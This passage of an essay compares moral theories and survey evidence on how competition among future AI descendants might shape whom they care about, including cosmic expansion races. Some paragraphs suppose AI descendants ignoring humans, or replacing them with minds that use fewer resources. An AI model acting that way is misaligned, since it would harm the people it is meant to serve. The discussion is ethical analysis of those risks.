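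He also concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most awkward rival imaginable and then show that good values lose to it. Competition might never produce a pure power maximizer, but selection could still push in that direction. If agents that value growth slightly for its own sake grow slightly faster, they become more common, and the same pressure then acts on their successors. Christiano's 2013 essay gives this worry some support. He observed that organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want to expand for some other purpose struggle to do so without compromising their values, though he hoped that better planners would be different.

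### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Competition can also waste resources even when nobody values waste, but Carlsmith treats this as a separate and easier problem. Suppose two lineages are settling 100 galaxies, and either can move faster by burning some of what it claims as fuel.

| | Galaxies a lineage claims | Galaxies it burns | Galaxies it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lineage races | 50 | 0 | 50 |
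| It races alone | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Only its rival races | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both race | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Each lineage has more left if it races, whatever the other does, so both race and end with 30 galaxies instead of 50. Both would sign an agreement to stop if they could trust it, and lineages that can read each other's code might be able to. Arms races work the same way, since each side would rather have fewer weapons if the other did too.

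If one of the two is a power maximizer that counts the galaxies it claims and doesn't care whether it burns them, it has no reason to accept an even deal, because it claims 50 whether both race or neither does. Carlsmith concludes that coordination won't work with such an agent. That may be slightly too strong, because in this example the other lineage could let it claim 60 and keep 40 unburnt for itself, which is better than the 30 it would have left after a race. But the deal gives the other lineage 10 fewer galaxies than an even split and makes the power maximizer stronger in any later contest. A power maximizer that enjoyed the burning itself would refuse this deal too.

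Carlsmith's alternative is to prevent anyone from creating power maximizers or to keep those that exist from growing, which requires a lot of control over everyone else. He finds this frightening too, because whoever has that control could abuse it or make mistakes with it.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes a race in which settlers spread from star to star, and each colony launches new "seeds" towards stars farther out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only the settlers who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the frontier. Settlers who pause to enjoy a star fall behind, and faster ones reach the remaining stars first. Hanson (2008) added that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, since uncoordinated competition lets selection determine that behaviour.

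### What benevolence costs in an expanding civilisation

Carl Shulman argued against this kind of pessimism in a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread almost exactly as fast if they expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

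To do this, a Eudaimonian probe needs to carry instructions about what to do at the end. It already needs an AI, star charts and a vast technical library, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to its data. The data is a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. After a Locust probe had travelled 10 billion light years, a Eudaimonian one would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than four days' travel. Over the 2.5 million light years to Andromeda, the delay would be about 79 seconds. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

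Even a one-trillionth advantage would be decisive if space were endless, since the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Shulman puts the reachable region at a few billion light years, which limits the effect of selection. An even split between the two would give half as much happiness as a universe with only Eudaimonians.

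The number of generations matters for the same reason. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes short hops between stars. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and so gives selection less opportunity to act. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations. Over that many generations, a variant that leaves 0.1 per cent more descendants per generation than its rival increases its ratio to that rival about 22,000-fold. If probes fly directly between galaxies and the journey takes two generations, the ratio increases by only 0.2 per cent. However, a settlement plan with few generations isn't necessarily the fastest, so competition might push settlers towards a different plan.

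The probes' values also have to stay intact throughout the journey. If each act of copying had a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a probe's goals, only about 37 per cent of lineages would still have the original goals after 1,000 generations. Shulman notes that computers can compare several copies and correct errors, which animals can't do with their genes. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of corruption falls to about 3 in a million per generation, or 0.3 per cent over 1,000 generations. This protects goals from copying errors, but not from a successor that redesigns itself and misunderstands what its predecessor wanted.

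A commenter on Shulman's post agreed with the reasoning but thought it demanded a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it. Another reader worried that the probes themselves might suffer, for example if running out of energy felt like starving. Shulman thought any such suffering would change the total very little, since a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little computing power. His reply doesn't address the view that creating even one suffering probe is wrong.

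Competing now and acting on values later works best for beings who don't exist yet, since a happy population can begin in a billion years as well as now. People and animals alive today can't wait. Protecting them might eventually take a tiny share of a lineage's resources, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light and the lineage could collect the rest. But AI descendants will probably compete on Earth first, for the same land and electricity that people and animals use. Protection would therefore require the greatest sacrifice at the start, when people and animals are most vulnerable.

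Delaying launch is also much worse than carrying a heavy payload. A lineage that spent ten years debating whether to launch would arrive ten years late at every galaxy, unless it could fly faster than rivals already trying to fly as fast as possible. To make up the delay on the way to Andromeda, it would need to fly faster by one part in 250,000, which is four million times Shulman's payload penalty.

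### Attack, defence and waste

Waiting to act on its values makes sense for a lineage only if it can keep what it has claimed. If attackers usually win wars between galaxies, every lineage has to keep putting resources into weapons and never gets to act on its other values. Carlsmith notes that power maximizers would be especially bad neighbours in that case, since they like building weapons and don't want to stop.

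The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that war between galaxies favours the defender. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with the long-term future, presented his analysis because it bears on whether the universe ends up mostly peaceful or mostly violent. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that an invasion ship has to carry fuel for braking, because machinery at home can push it up to speed but nothing at the destination will slow it down. If each tonne that arrives needs nine tonnes of braking fuel, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes to land one.

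The defender has the advantage because it already has a galaxy's worth of factories, while the invader has only what it brought. The fuel needed for braking doesn't by itself favour the defender, since settlers heading for an empty galaxy have to brake too.

The physics is far from settled. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous online critique, objects that Millidge underestimates how much a laser beam spreads over such distances. The objection is sound for a single mirror. If the mirror were one kilometre across, its infrared beam would be more than six times as wide as Neptune's orbit by the time it reached Andromeda, though a larger array would keep the beam narrower. But the spread mostly weakens the attacker, because the defender can wait to fire until the ships are close. Carlsmith is sceptical of confident claims that defence wins, and a weapon that could destroy a whole region without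 capturing it would make fortifications nearly useless.

If defence is much easier than attack, power maximizers keep only the galaxies they reach first, and everyone else can stop racing and use the rest as they like. The waste is then limited to the resources lineages burn while racing, and Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn less and less as the last unclaimed galaxies run out, because extra speed would no longer gain them anything. But strong defences protect every lineage whatever its values, so if one filled its galaxy with suffering minds, no outsider could force it to stop.

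## How reflective people might judge each outcome

Few people today have an opinion on whether it would be acceptable for AI descendants to care about one another and ignore humans, and many of those who do would change their minds if they knew more. For questions like this, philosophers often ask what people would value if they were better informed and had time to think. This approach is called idealized reflection, and its three best-known versions can lead to different judgements.

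### Three versions of idealized reflection

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. It is consistent, dispassionate and disinterested, with no special ties to anyone. To judge whether pigs should be kept in crates, it would have to imagine what the pigs feel as vividly as the pleasure people get from eating them.

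The rule that an ideal observer has no special ties affects its judgments. The observer might approve of mothers who save their own children first, but it would never feel as a mother does, and people who value loyalty may think a good judge should have such feelings. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently.

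John Rawls described a second method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements she is confident of, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker when they clash. Suppose she believes that torturing dogs is wrong, crating pigs is fine, and only a being's suffering matters. If she learns that a crated pig suffers as much as a tortured dog, she has to give up one of the three beliefs. She might decide that crating pigs is wrong, or that suffering isn't all that matters. People who start with different convictions can therefore reach different conclusions.

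The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a third version in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. The process starts from humans only, so it would protect pigs and AI descendants if the extrapolated humans wanted to protect them. Yudkowsky trusted that people who ought to care about them would come to do so.

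### Carlsmith's objection

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, Carlsmith examined the idea that whatever a person would value after ideal reflection is valuable relative to her for that reason. This idea works well for simple mistakes. If a man loves a puppy that is really an unfeeling robot, he would change his mind on learning the truth and be glad to know it.

Other cases are harder. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. It can't explain why to a human, but it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. No independent fact can settle which, because the theory defines the right answer as whatever the right kind of reflection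 produces.

People would also have to choose the right kind of reflection. The same person might end up with different values if she learned the same facts in a different order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists, and asks whether an ideal reflection would include reading it. A person could choose the procedure by her present preferences, but those may conflict, and relying on them would mean she could never be wrong about the procedure. Choosing it by the preferences she would have after reflection would be circular, because those depend on the procedure. Her approval afterward would not show that she had chosen well, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

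Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. He expects nearly all of his many possible idealized selves to agree on some things, such as not devoting their lives to eating bricks. He would treat them as advisers whose authority he can accept or refuse. A similar approach works for judging what selection might produce. Moral philosophers have developed very different starting points, and a judgement that people reach from several of them depends less on any one.

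### Four outcomes

In one possible future, AI descendants do nearly all the work and human labour earns nothing. Eight billion people live alongside a trillion outdated artificial minds that can suffer and also have nothing to sell. The powerful AI descendants might treat both groups in any of four ways.

| Outcome | What powerful AI descendants do | What this means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wide concern | Protect every being that can suffer | They live well |
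| Honest trade | Keep agreements with one another and ignore anyone who can't repay them | They live on whatever property they still own |
| Loyal groups | Look after their own lineage, including its weak members, and leave others in peace | They are safe from attack, but get help only if some lineage counts them as members |
| AIs only | Protect all artificial minds, strong or weak | They get what is left over, as wild animals do now |

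### Impartial welfare

Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. He included every being that can feel pleasure or pain. Peter Singer illustrated the same idea in 1972 with a well-known example. A man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if he ruins his clothes, and Singer argued that the man has the same duty to help a starving child on the other side of the world.

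An impartialist of this kind would choose wide concern, because the powerless can suffer as much as the powerful. She would rank the other outcomes by the total welfare lost to neglect. Suppose every neglected being loses 10 units of welfare. Honest trade neglects all 1,008 billion of the powerless, a loss of 10,080 billion units. The AIs-only outcome protects the trillion artificial minds and neglects only the 8 billion people, a loss of 80 billion units, or less than 1 per cent as much. She would regret that outcome but rate it almost as highly as wide concern. If artificial minds feel nothing, however, the AIs-only outcome would be a disaster, because the people it neglects would be the only ones among the powerless who need protection.

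Sidgwick defended most ordinary loyalty because he thought people usually do more good by helping those they know. An impartialist could therefore accept groups that favor their own members if the groups were about equally rich. She would object if one lineage had plenty to spare while another's members suffered.

Even wide moral concern might not save humanity if it were impartial. An AI with such concern could decide, as Hendrycks feared, that people use too much land and energy, and replace them with minds that live more happily on less. Some impartialists reply that killing someone who wants to go on living is a harm that creating a new happy life can't make up for.

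### Equal moral status

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have a dignity that can't be traded against other goods, so nobody may treat them merely as a means. He meant all rational beings, not only humans, so an AI that could reason and set its own aims might qualify. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gave a contractualist version of equal status. On his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. People object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

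A contractualist would condemn honest trade. A woman who will starve under it can reasonably reject a principle that lets the strong ignore anyone unable to give them something in return, since feeding her would take a tiny part of what they own. She can reject the AIs-only outcome for the same reason, because care for a trillion others doesn't feed her. A contractualist would therefore condemn that outcome too, though an impartialist might rate it as nearly perfect.

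Reflective people could accept AI descendants that are loyal to their own groups. People may put their own families first as long as they respect everyone's rights and help strangers in desperate need when they easily can. A peaceful lineage that let its neighbours starve when it could easily have helped would not meet that standard.

Equal status also rules out some kinds of kindness. AI descendants might keep people healthy and entertained while making every decision for them. An impartialist would object only if this made people less happy. A Kantian would object even if it didn't, because adults are entitled to make their own decisions.

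Kant drew a line below rational beings, and thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people callous towards one another. This is worrying because AI descendants that reasoned far better than humans might draw the line above us. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that animals are ends in themselves too. Scanlon allowed that a trustee might object on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself. Either approach would make people safer, since their protection wouldn't depend on how well they reason.

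### Mutual advantage

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defines morality as the restraints that agents who care about their own interests would each accept in return for the others' restraint. By this standard, honest trade is fully just, wide moral concern is optional, and the AIs-only outcome wrongs nobody once people have nothing to contribute. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale" of such a morality.

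His approach is appealing because it requires no sympathy. An AI descendant that cared about nobody else would be unmoved by a drowning child, but it could still see why it should keep its agreements.

David Hume considered a similar case in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in this position towards Indians, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

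In 1990 Allen Buchanan, who later co-authored the threat thesis, criticised Gauthier's approach for abandoning people who cannot contribute. He argued that people have claims because of their needs and interests, whatever they produce. He also pointed out that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. Someone with severe dyslexia may do well in a farming village and badly in an office economy. Whoever designs the economy therefore influences who can contribute, and a theory that gives rights only to contributors gives no basis for judging whether the design was fair. AI descendants might build factories without air or light and then ignore people because they can't work there.

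Gauthier's approach can still offer people some protection. People are useful to AI developers now, as engineers, customers and suppliers of electricity, so they could bargain for guarantees that last after their work ends, as workers earn pensions. Honest agents would keep those guarantees. But this assumes that the AI descendants would keep a promise even once they could safely break it, which critics doubt more than any other part of Gauthier's theory. The approach also does nothing for hens, which cannot bargain.

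### Partiality

In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams denied that preferring humans is like racism. Racists usually feel they need a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas people openly treat "she's a human being" as a reason to help. Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view. He argued that things matter to somebody, and that in our case that somebody is human. He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought that anyone who was convinced by their argument and helped them would be taking the wrong side.

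Humans who agree with Williams have good reason to prevent the AIs-only outcome. But they have no argument that the AI descendants would have to accept, because an artificial mind's preference for its own kind is as justified as our preference for humans.

Samuel Scheffler defends narrower loyalties. He argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs don't. Someone who helped his friends only when doing so was best for the world wouldn't really value them as friends. This argument supports favouritism within a lineage whose members have lived and worked together, but gives much less support to favouritism between two copies that have never met, since shared code is not a relationship. Scheffler also doesn't think loyalty cancels what people owe to strangers.

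Confucian philosophers think concern should weaken with distance but never stop. In the fourth century BCE Mencius argued against the followers of Mozi, who wanted people to care about other families as they did about their own. Mencius taught that affection begins with parents and extends in weaker forms to other people and then to animals. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, with no thought of reward. A Confucian would therefore find honest trade heartless, accept loyal groups if some concern reached beyond them, and prefer wide concern as long as it was stronger for those closest.

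Mencius also reproached a king who had spared a frightened ox on its way to be sacrificed but did little for his own subjects. AI descendants that cared about every outdated program but not about humans might deserve the same reproach. Humans made them, and if that makes humans something like their parents, humans have one of the strongest claims to their care. Mencius did not consider whether designing a mind creates that kind of bond.

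### Where the four views agree

| Outcome | Impartial welfare | Equal moral status | Mutual advantage | Partiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide concern | Best | Right, if people keep control of their lives | Optional | Right, if those closest get more |
| Honest trade | Very bad | Unjust | Just | Heartless |
| Loyal groups | Bad where groups are unequal | Allowed, with a duty to rescue | Allowed | Right, within limits |
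| AIs only | Nearly the best, if AIs can feel | Unjust | Allowed | Wrong in human eyes |

People who hold any of these views could accept a minimum under which nobody starves and nobody suffers cruelty when preventing it would take little. Gauthier would treat this as generosity and the others as a duty. All of them would also want agents to keep their agreements. This overlap may cover many cases, because meeting people's basic needs could take few resources.

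Reflective people would disagree about everything above the minimum. An impartialist would want the rest of the economy to produce as much welfare as possible, wherever it occurs, while a Confucian would want much of it to stay with families and communities. They would disagree most about the AIs-only outcome. An impartialist who thinks artificial minds can feel would rank it second, but someone who shares Williams's loyalty to humans might rank it last.

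### What people value now

Most people have never adopted any of these theories, so their present attitudes are a useful check. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked people to place each of 30 beings and things in one of four rings. An item scored 3 in the inner circle, for those a person feels responsible for protecting, 2 in the outer circle, 1 in the fringes and 0 outside, so totals could run from 0 to 90. The 117 Americans in their first study averaged about 44, or roughly 1.5 per item, which is halfway between the fringes and the outer circle.

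Murderers and other villains scored lower than plants. None of the theories fits this well, because villains, unlike plants, can suffer and reason. People apparently think that someone can forfeit moral concern by behaving badly. If AI descendants inherited that attitude, how they treated people might depend on what they thought people had done to them.

In later studies, Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more willing to give up their own lives for others, from human outsiders to animals and plants, and were more likely to volunteer. But the scale's 30 items included no AI system, so it can't measure where people would place one.

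Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (*Universalism*, 2025) surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked respondents how they would divide a hypothetical 1,000 dollars, adjusted for local incomes, between a stranger and someone closer to them, keeping none for themselves. The closer person was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnicity, depending on the question. Another question asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

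About 26 per cent of people always split the money equally between a stranger and someone closer, while 17 per cent gave strangers a fifth or less. The average share given to the stranger ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia. The paper's simple model assumes that people divide money in proportion to how much they care about each recipient. In that model, giving 26 per cent means that a stranger's interests count for about a third as much as those of someone closer, and giving 46 per cent means they count for about 85 per cent as much.

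The measure has an important limit for questions about moral circles because it records how evenly people care, not how much. A person who cared about nobody could also split the money equally. An agent that treats everybody alike may be indifferent to everybody, just as honest traders are indifferent to the powerless.

People also judge helping by who loses out. According to *Biased Benevolence*, which reports four studies, people think it less moral to help distant strangers when the same resources could have helped someone closer, and they think worse of the helper's relationships. Mencius would have recognised this judgement, but Sidgwick would have called it a mistake unless the closer person was easier to help.

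The fear behind it may be exaggerated. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues surveyed 1,716 Americans for *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* and found that those who believed in helping everyone equally expressed more concern for others overall and spread it more evenly. For *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied people who actually behave impartially, and found that their partners reported relationships as good as other people's. Those partners were also unusually altruistic, so a more typical partner might have minded the impartiality.

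### How far present attitudes predict reflective ones

Many people who give more to their own families seem to think that they should, rather than doing so only from weakness, so holding them to their own ideals wouldn't make them impartial. Both versions of the 60-country study suggest this. The earlier one, *Moral Universalism*, attributed almost all the variation to differences in people's moral views about how to treat different relationships. The published version is more cautious and interprets the answers as preferences or beliefs about moral obligation.

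Education doesn't move everyone's moral views in the same direction either. Cappelen and colleagues predicted that graduates and city dwellers would be more universalist, and in Western Europe, the United States and Australia they were. Elsewhere, well-educated city dwellers were less universalist than other people. University teaches people facts and exposes them to arguments, though it isn't ideal reflection, and here it had opposite effects in different parts of the world.

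People's circumstances also affect their judgments. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, a study of 36 countries, found smaller moral circles where people trusted one another less and believed that inequality was high. Measured income inequality made no difference. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that people care about fewer others when they feel threatened. It also makes it harder to extrapolate what people would value on reflection, because the same person might reach different values in a calm country than in one where people feel threatened. Firth's dispassionate observer resembles the person in the calm country, but someone who had lived through a war might say that calm people underestimate danger.

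Arguments change some minds. The students who spent an hour on the ethics of eating meat were noticeably more likely to condemn factory farming afterwards, though most still didn't. Present attitudes are probably a good guide to judgements nearly everyone shares, such as that it is wrong to let a child starve to save a trivial sum, but they are a poor guide to how people would weigh a trillion artificial minds, because almost nobody has thought about it.

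### Convergence or bargaining

If everyone reflected for long enough, they might come to agree, or still disagree and have to bargain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that full agreement on the best future is unlikely, even with superintelligent advisers.

People today seem to agree on a good deal, but Forethought gives several reasons not to rely on that agreement. Almost everyone wants health and wealth because they are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while ultimately wanting very different things. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also reflected little so far, and small differences between their views may grow large as they reflect more.

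The essay then considers whether there are moral truths to discover. If there are, they may be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them, or even learn them. If there aren't, nothing would lead different people to the same conclusions when they reflect. Even two people who became convinced that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest, and about what kind of mind produces them with the fewest resources.

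Forethought doubts the common view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with AIs. The preferences humans share are too vague to settle the details of an ideal future. Only something outside human nature could settle them, such as an especially strong argument or something in the experience of happiness itself, and it might persuade AIs as well. So if humans would converge, AI descendants that reflected might join them, and might then see for themselves whether leaving people out was wrong. If AIs wouldn't converge with us, humans probably wouldn't fully agree with each other either.

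This argument is convincing about ideal futures but less so about the four outcomes here. People who can't agree on the best possible experience can still agree that starvation is bad. The overlap between the four views suggests that reflection could lead people to agree on a minimum even if they still disagreed about the rest.

Reflective people might also not want to act on the conclusions they would reach after more reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying her partner a birthday present. She may suspect that after years of thought she would see no reason to put her partner's interests above a stranger's and would spend the money differently, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Scheffler would say that she is right to buy it and that her reflection would be mistaken.

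Even if people stay divided, trade could give most of them what they want. In one of the essay's examples, people with ordinary tastes shape the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants as much welfare as possible uses all the other galaxies. Each group gets a future it considers close to ideal. A similar deal could let those who share Williams's loyalty keep the solar system for humans and leave the rest to impartialists.

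Trade works less well between people with similar ambitions. Two groups that each wanted to fill the universe with worship of a different god would have little to offer each other, although either could make a deal with someone who only wanted to protect forests. Concentrated power could also prevent good bargains, since a handful of rulers are unlikely to include anyone with the right values. Under majority rule, most voters could ban something they cared little about but a minority valued highly. Threats are the worst danger. If suffering counts for more than happiness, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

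A compromise among moral views is a bargain for mutual advantage, so it has the weakness Buchanan saw in Gauthier's theory, because hens and outdated programs could not take part in the negotiations. Forethought expects, however, that a minority who cared about digital minds could persuade an indifferent majority to treat those minds better, as long as this required little of the majority.

Wealth alone may not create many such people. By the essay's estimate, the world's billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about 50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Beyond a certain point, people have little use for more comfort, but they can always want more monuments than their rivals.

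The timing of a bargain could therefore make a large difference. Many people alive now would probably give up any claim to distant galaxies for a secure and comfortable life, leaving the galaxies to people with more generous plans for them. If the bargain came after everyone was already comfortable, they might want the galaxies too.

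## Whether it matters that selection caused the change

Suppose two populations of AI descendants both protect every being that can suffer. In one, protectors displaced the others because customers preferred to deal with them. In the other, a few protectors persuaded the others by argument. A pig would be equally safe in both, at least for now, so anyone who judges a moral circle only by whom it includes should rate the two the same.

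If the descendants claim that their wide circle is the right one, an outsider can still use its cause to judge how much weight their opinion deserves. The cause also affects whether the pig will be safe in a hundred years, since customers can change their minds.

### When a cause undermines a belief

Explaining where a value came from is not enough reason to dismiss it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the example of a medical theory that Karl Marx had a painful skin disease, which caused self-loathing and so gave him his ideas about alienation. Even if the theory is right, anyone who wants to refute Marx still has to find fault with his reasons.

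Some causes do undermine a belief, though. If a man decided by tossing a coin that a medicine works, and later remembers the coin, he should stop believing it unless he has since found better evidence. Kahane calls this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Its premises are that some process explains why a person holds a belief and that the process doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is that the person isn't justified in holding the belief. The belief may still be true, since the coin may have landed the right way. Both sides of a dispute can hold beliefs with causes that don't track the truth, so debunking one side doesn't vindicate the other.

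### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) applied this reasoning to all human values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She starts by noting that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their young, so they would leave few descendants.

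Street thinks selection shaped unreflective inclinations, such as the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and that these strongly influenced the moral opinions people formed later. She doesn't claim that genes fix those opinions. Male lions often kill cubs they didn't father, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. Street argues that if humans had evolved like that, their considered ethics would have been very different too.

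She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad no matter what anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to these truths.

If the realist says that there is no relation, then selection pushed human values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. The realist may answer that people can correct their values by reasoning. But Street says that people can only test some of their values against others, so if most of the values they started with are wrong, the tests are unreliable too.

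The realist might say instead that our ancestors left more descendants because they could tell what was truly good. Street thinks this is poor science. A mother who felt bound to feed her children left more descendants because the children got fed. That explanation doesn't need the further claim that feeding them was truly good.

Street rejects realism and holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own values. On this view things can still matter, but there is no truth independent of those values for selection to have missed.

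Critics reply that Street's argument would undermine too many beliefs. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends her against Katia Vavova's version of this objection, that the argument leads to scepticism about everything. Nobody can check their senses without using their senses, so if every belief needed an independent check, hardly any would survive. But an explanation of why good eyesight helped our ancestors has to mention the real cliffs they avoided, whereas an explanation of why parental love helped them needn't mention real value.

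### How far the argument reaches

Many philosophers use debunking more selectively, against beliefs they want to discredit. Joshua Greene, for example, asks whether people neglect distant children only because their ancestors could never have met any. Kahane points out that evolution also explains why people care about children at all. So if a feeling's origin discredits it, the argument gives as much reason to care about nobody as to care about everybody.

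He compares this to a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. A critic tells the man that his garden isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is pointless too.

Kahane concludes that if debunking works at all, it undermines a great many values, including some of the most basic. Debunking also works only if realism is true, because without independent truths about value, it makes no sense to ask whether selection tracked them.

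### Whether impartial concern escapes

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that one moral belief, Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's, may survive the objection that selection shaped our moral beliefs. They propose that a moral intuition is as reliable as it can be if people who reflect carefully find it self-evident, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and evolution or some similar process doesn't plausibly explain it. Selection explains why we favour ourselves and our families, but they can't see how it would lead anyone to think that a complete stranger matters equally. They attribute that thought to the general ability to reason, which also lets people do higher mathematics.

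Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts all this for the sake of argument and still finds a problem. The principle requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what their good is. Singer would say that suffering is bad, but few beliefs are easier to explain by selection, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. So if evolution debunks favouritism, it also debunks the belief that suffering is bad, and if careful reasoning can rescue one belief, it can rescue the other. This seems right, and it leaves the principle either without an account of what is good or no better supported than its rivals.

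Others doubt that impartial concern is better protected from evolutionary debunking than self-interest. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is as open to debunking as self-interest. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues instead that egoism escapes debunking as well as impartiality does, because selection favours creatures that care about themselves and their kin, and so would produce neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality.

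Crisp has nonetheless moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion for a different reason. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first group seem less rational to him.

The evidence that careful thinkers agree is weak as well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite versions of the Golden Rule in five religious and ethical traditions, but Cofnas, in *The Golden Rule* (2022), finds that only Christianity treats the rule as the core of morality. Most rabbinic commentators took the biblical command to love one's fellow to mean a fellow Jew, and Confucians rejected impartial concern outright. Cofnas suggests the rule became popular because teachers who wanted people to cooperate found that it helped to ask them to imagine being in someone else's place. That works whether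 or not strangers really matter equally.

### If selection widened the circle

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument depends on selection being unable to produce impartial concern. Selection might produce it among AI descendants if observers rewarded agents that help the powerless, or if buyers kept choosing caring systems for centuries. Selection would then explain why the descendants believe that everyone matters, without assuming that the belief is true.

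People who hold the same belief today would still have their own grounds for it, since what AI descendants think in the year 3000 can't have caused Sidgwick's opinions. But the descendants' agreement would no longer count as independent support. And if selection can produce impartial concern in some conditions, defenders of the principle would have to show that those conditions never occurred in human history. That could be difficult, since the ruler of a mixed empire gains if his subjects treat one another alike, and a religion that welcomes every stranger can gain converts.

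It also matters who does the selecting. If people keep only AI systems with wide concern, and have good reasons for doing so, the systems' beliefs are about as trustworthy as those people's judgement, just as a pupil who repeats what a good teacher says is usually right. In open competition, no one's judgement guides the selection, and the beliefs that spread are the ones that help their holders grow.

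AI descendants could in principle provide better evidence than humans can about whether suffering is bad. An agent with backups might not need pain to protect itself. If a lineage that had never felt pain, and had never learned from anyone who had, still concluded that a pig's pain was bad, the usual evolutionary explanation for that belief wouldn't apply. Today's language models can't provide this evidence, because they learn from human writing, which is full of the belief that pain is bad.

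The same reasoning applies if competition narrows the circle. If descendants believed that outsiders don't matter, the cause of their belief would be equally suspect.

### Convergence as evidence

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history supports moral realism. He claims that human values have become steadily more liberal, that sceptics can't explain why, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Slavery, torture as a punishment and the exclusion of women from politics were once respectable in most places, and few governments now defend them openly. Genes change too slowly to account for this shift.

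Some explanations of the trend don't require moral truth. If Buchanan and Powell are right that safety lets concern widen, peace and wealth could have produced much of it. Countries also copy one another, particularly the successful ones. Liberal powers were on the winning side of the Second World War and the Cold War. If they had lost, the trend might have been different, even though moral truth would presumably have been the same.

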